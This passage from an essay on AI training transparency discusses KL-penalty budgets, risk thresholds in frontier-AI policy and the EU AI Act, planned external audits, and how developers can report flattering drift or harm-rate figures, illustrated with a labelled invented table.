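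KL budgets have the same weakness, with tokens and responses in place of visits and patients. They also have a second weakness, because drift in nats means little without some reason to trust the reference model. A coefficient alone, such as β = 0.001, would be nearly useless in a registry for AI training, which would need to record at least the reference model, the direction of the divergence, the unit, the prompts and the drift reached.

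### Risk thresholds in policy

Policy proposals mostly set limits on what a model can do or how much harm it might cause. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes capability thresholds from risk thresholds. A capability threshold requires stronger safeguards for a model with some dangerous ability. A risk threshold might cap, in percentage points, how much a model may raise the chance of a cyberattack that causes a given amount of damage.

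"Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI" argues that risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably. It recommends that, for now, companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. This seems right. Nobody can run thousands of trials of a catastrophe, so a limit on its probability would depend heavily on expert guesses. Testing whether a model can carry out one step of an attack is much more practical.

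The European Union's *Code of Practice* for general-purpose AI (2025) similarly requires companies that sign its safety chapter to define measurable risk tiers, based on capabilities, and to explain how they will use them to decide whether a model's risk is acceptable. They may add risk estimates or measures of how the model tends to behave. Because companies choose their own tiers, two signatories could both comply while accepting different levels of risk.

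The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring disclosure of training settings. Developers of general-purpose models must document the training process, including what the model is designed to optimize for and the relevance of different parameters. A regulator could reasonably read this as covering a penalty coefficient, though the Act doesn't name one. Developers give the documentation to the regulator on request, so the public and rival developers couldn't use it to compare settings.

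Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31 (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The deadline implements a voluntary White House accord from September 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so it is not yet clear whether the auditors will examine training settings.

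None of these documents is known to contain an explicit request for a KL coefficient. An auditor would learn much more from a saved copy of the starting model, the full reward function, and a record of any limits the company set before training and whether it met them than from the coefficient alone. The auditor could measure drift directly against the starting model and apply Knox and colleagues' method to the reward function to find the harm rate at which the training reward breaks even.

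### Choosing the flattering measure

Once a number affects a company's reputation, the company has a reason to pick the version that looks best. Suppose a developer trains a model whose answers average 1,000 tokens and replaces the reference model several times during training. These invented figures could all be true of that model.

| What the developer measures | Drift |
|---|---|
| From the original model, on harmful requests, per response | 40 nats |
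| From the original model, on all prompts, per response | 10 nats |
| From the original model, on all prompts, per token | 0.01 nats |
| From the latest reference, on all prompts, per token | 0.0005 nats |

The first figure is 80,000 times the last. A developer could truthfully publish only the last one, but hardly any reader would guess the first.

Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017) found in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* that Apple's system used an ε of 1 or 2 for each piece of data it collected, but the total for one person could reach 16 a day, and the allowance renewed every day. The figure per piece of data was correct but gave little indication of how much protection a person got over a year. Outsiders found this by examining the software on their own computers, which they couldn't do with a model that runs only on a company's servers.

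Developers can also make their harm rates look better by choosing easy prompts or a lenient judge, or by running ten tests and publicizing the best three. Choosing the prompts, judge and pass mark before testing, and having somebody else run the test, would guard against this. Keeping some prompts secret would also stop a developer from training on them, though outsiders would then have to trust whoever wrote them.

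Coefficients are no less open to misleading comparisons. The Allen Institute could have advertised OLMo 2's KL penalty as a hundred times as strong as DeepSeek-R1's, and the ratio of the coefficients would have been accurate. If a developer advertises a harm rate, a skeptical rival can at least run its own prompts and publish a different number.
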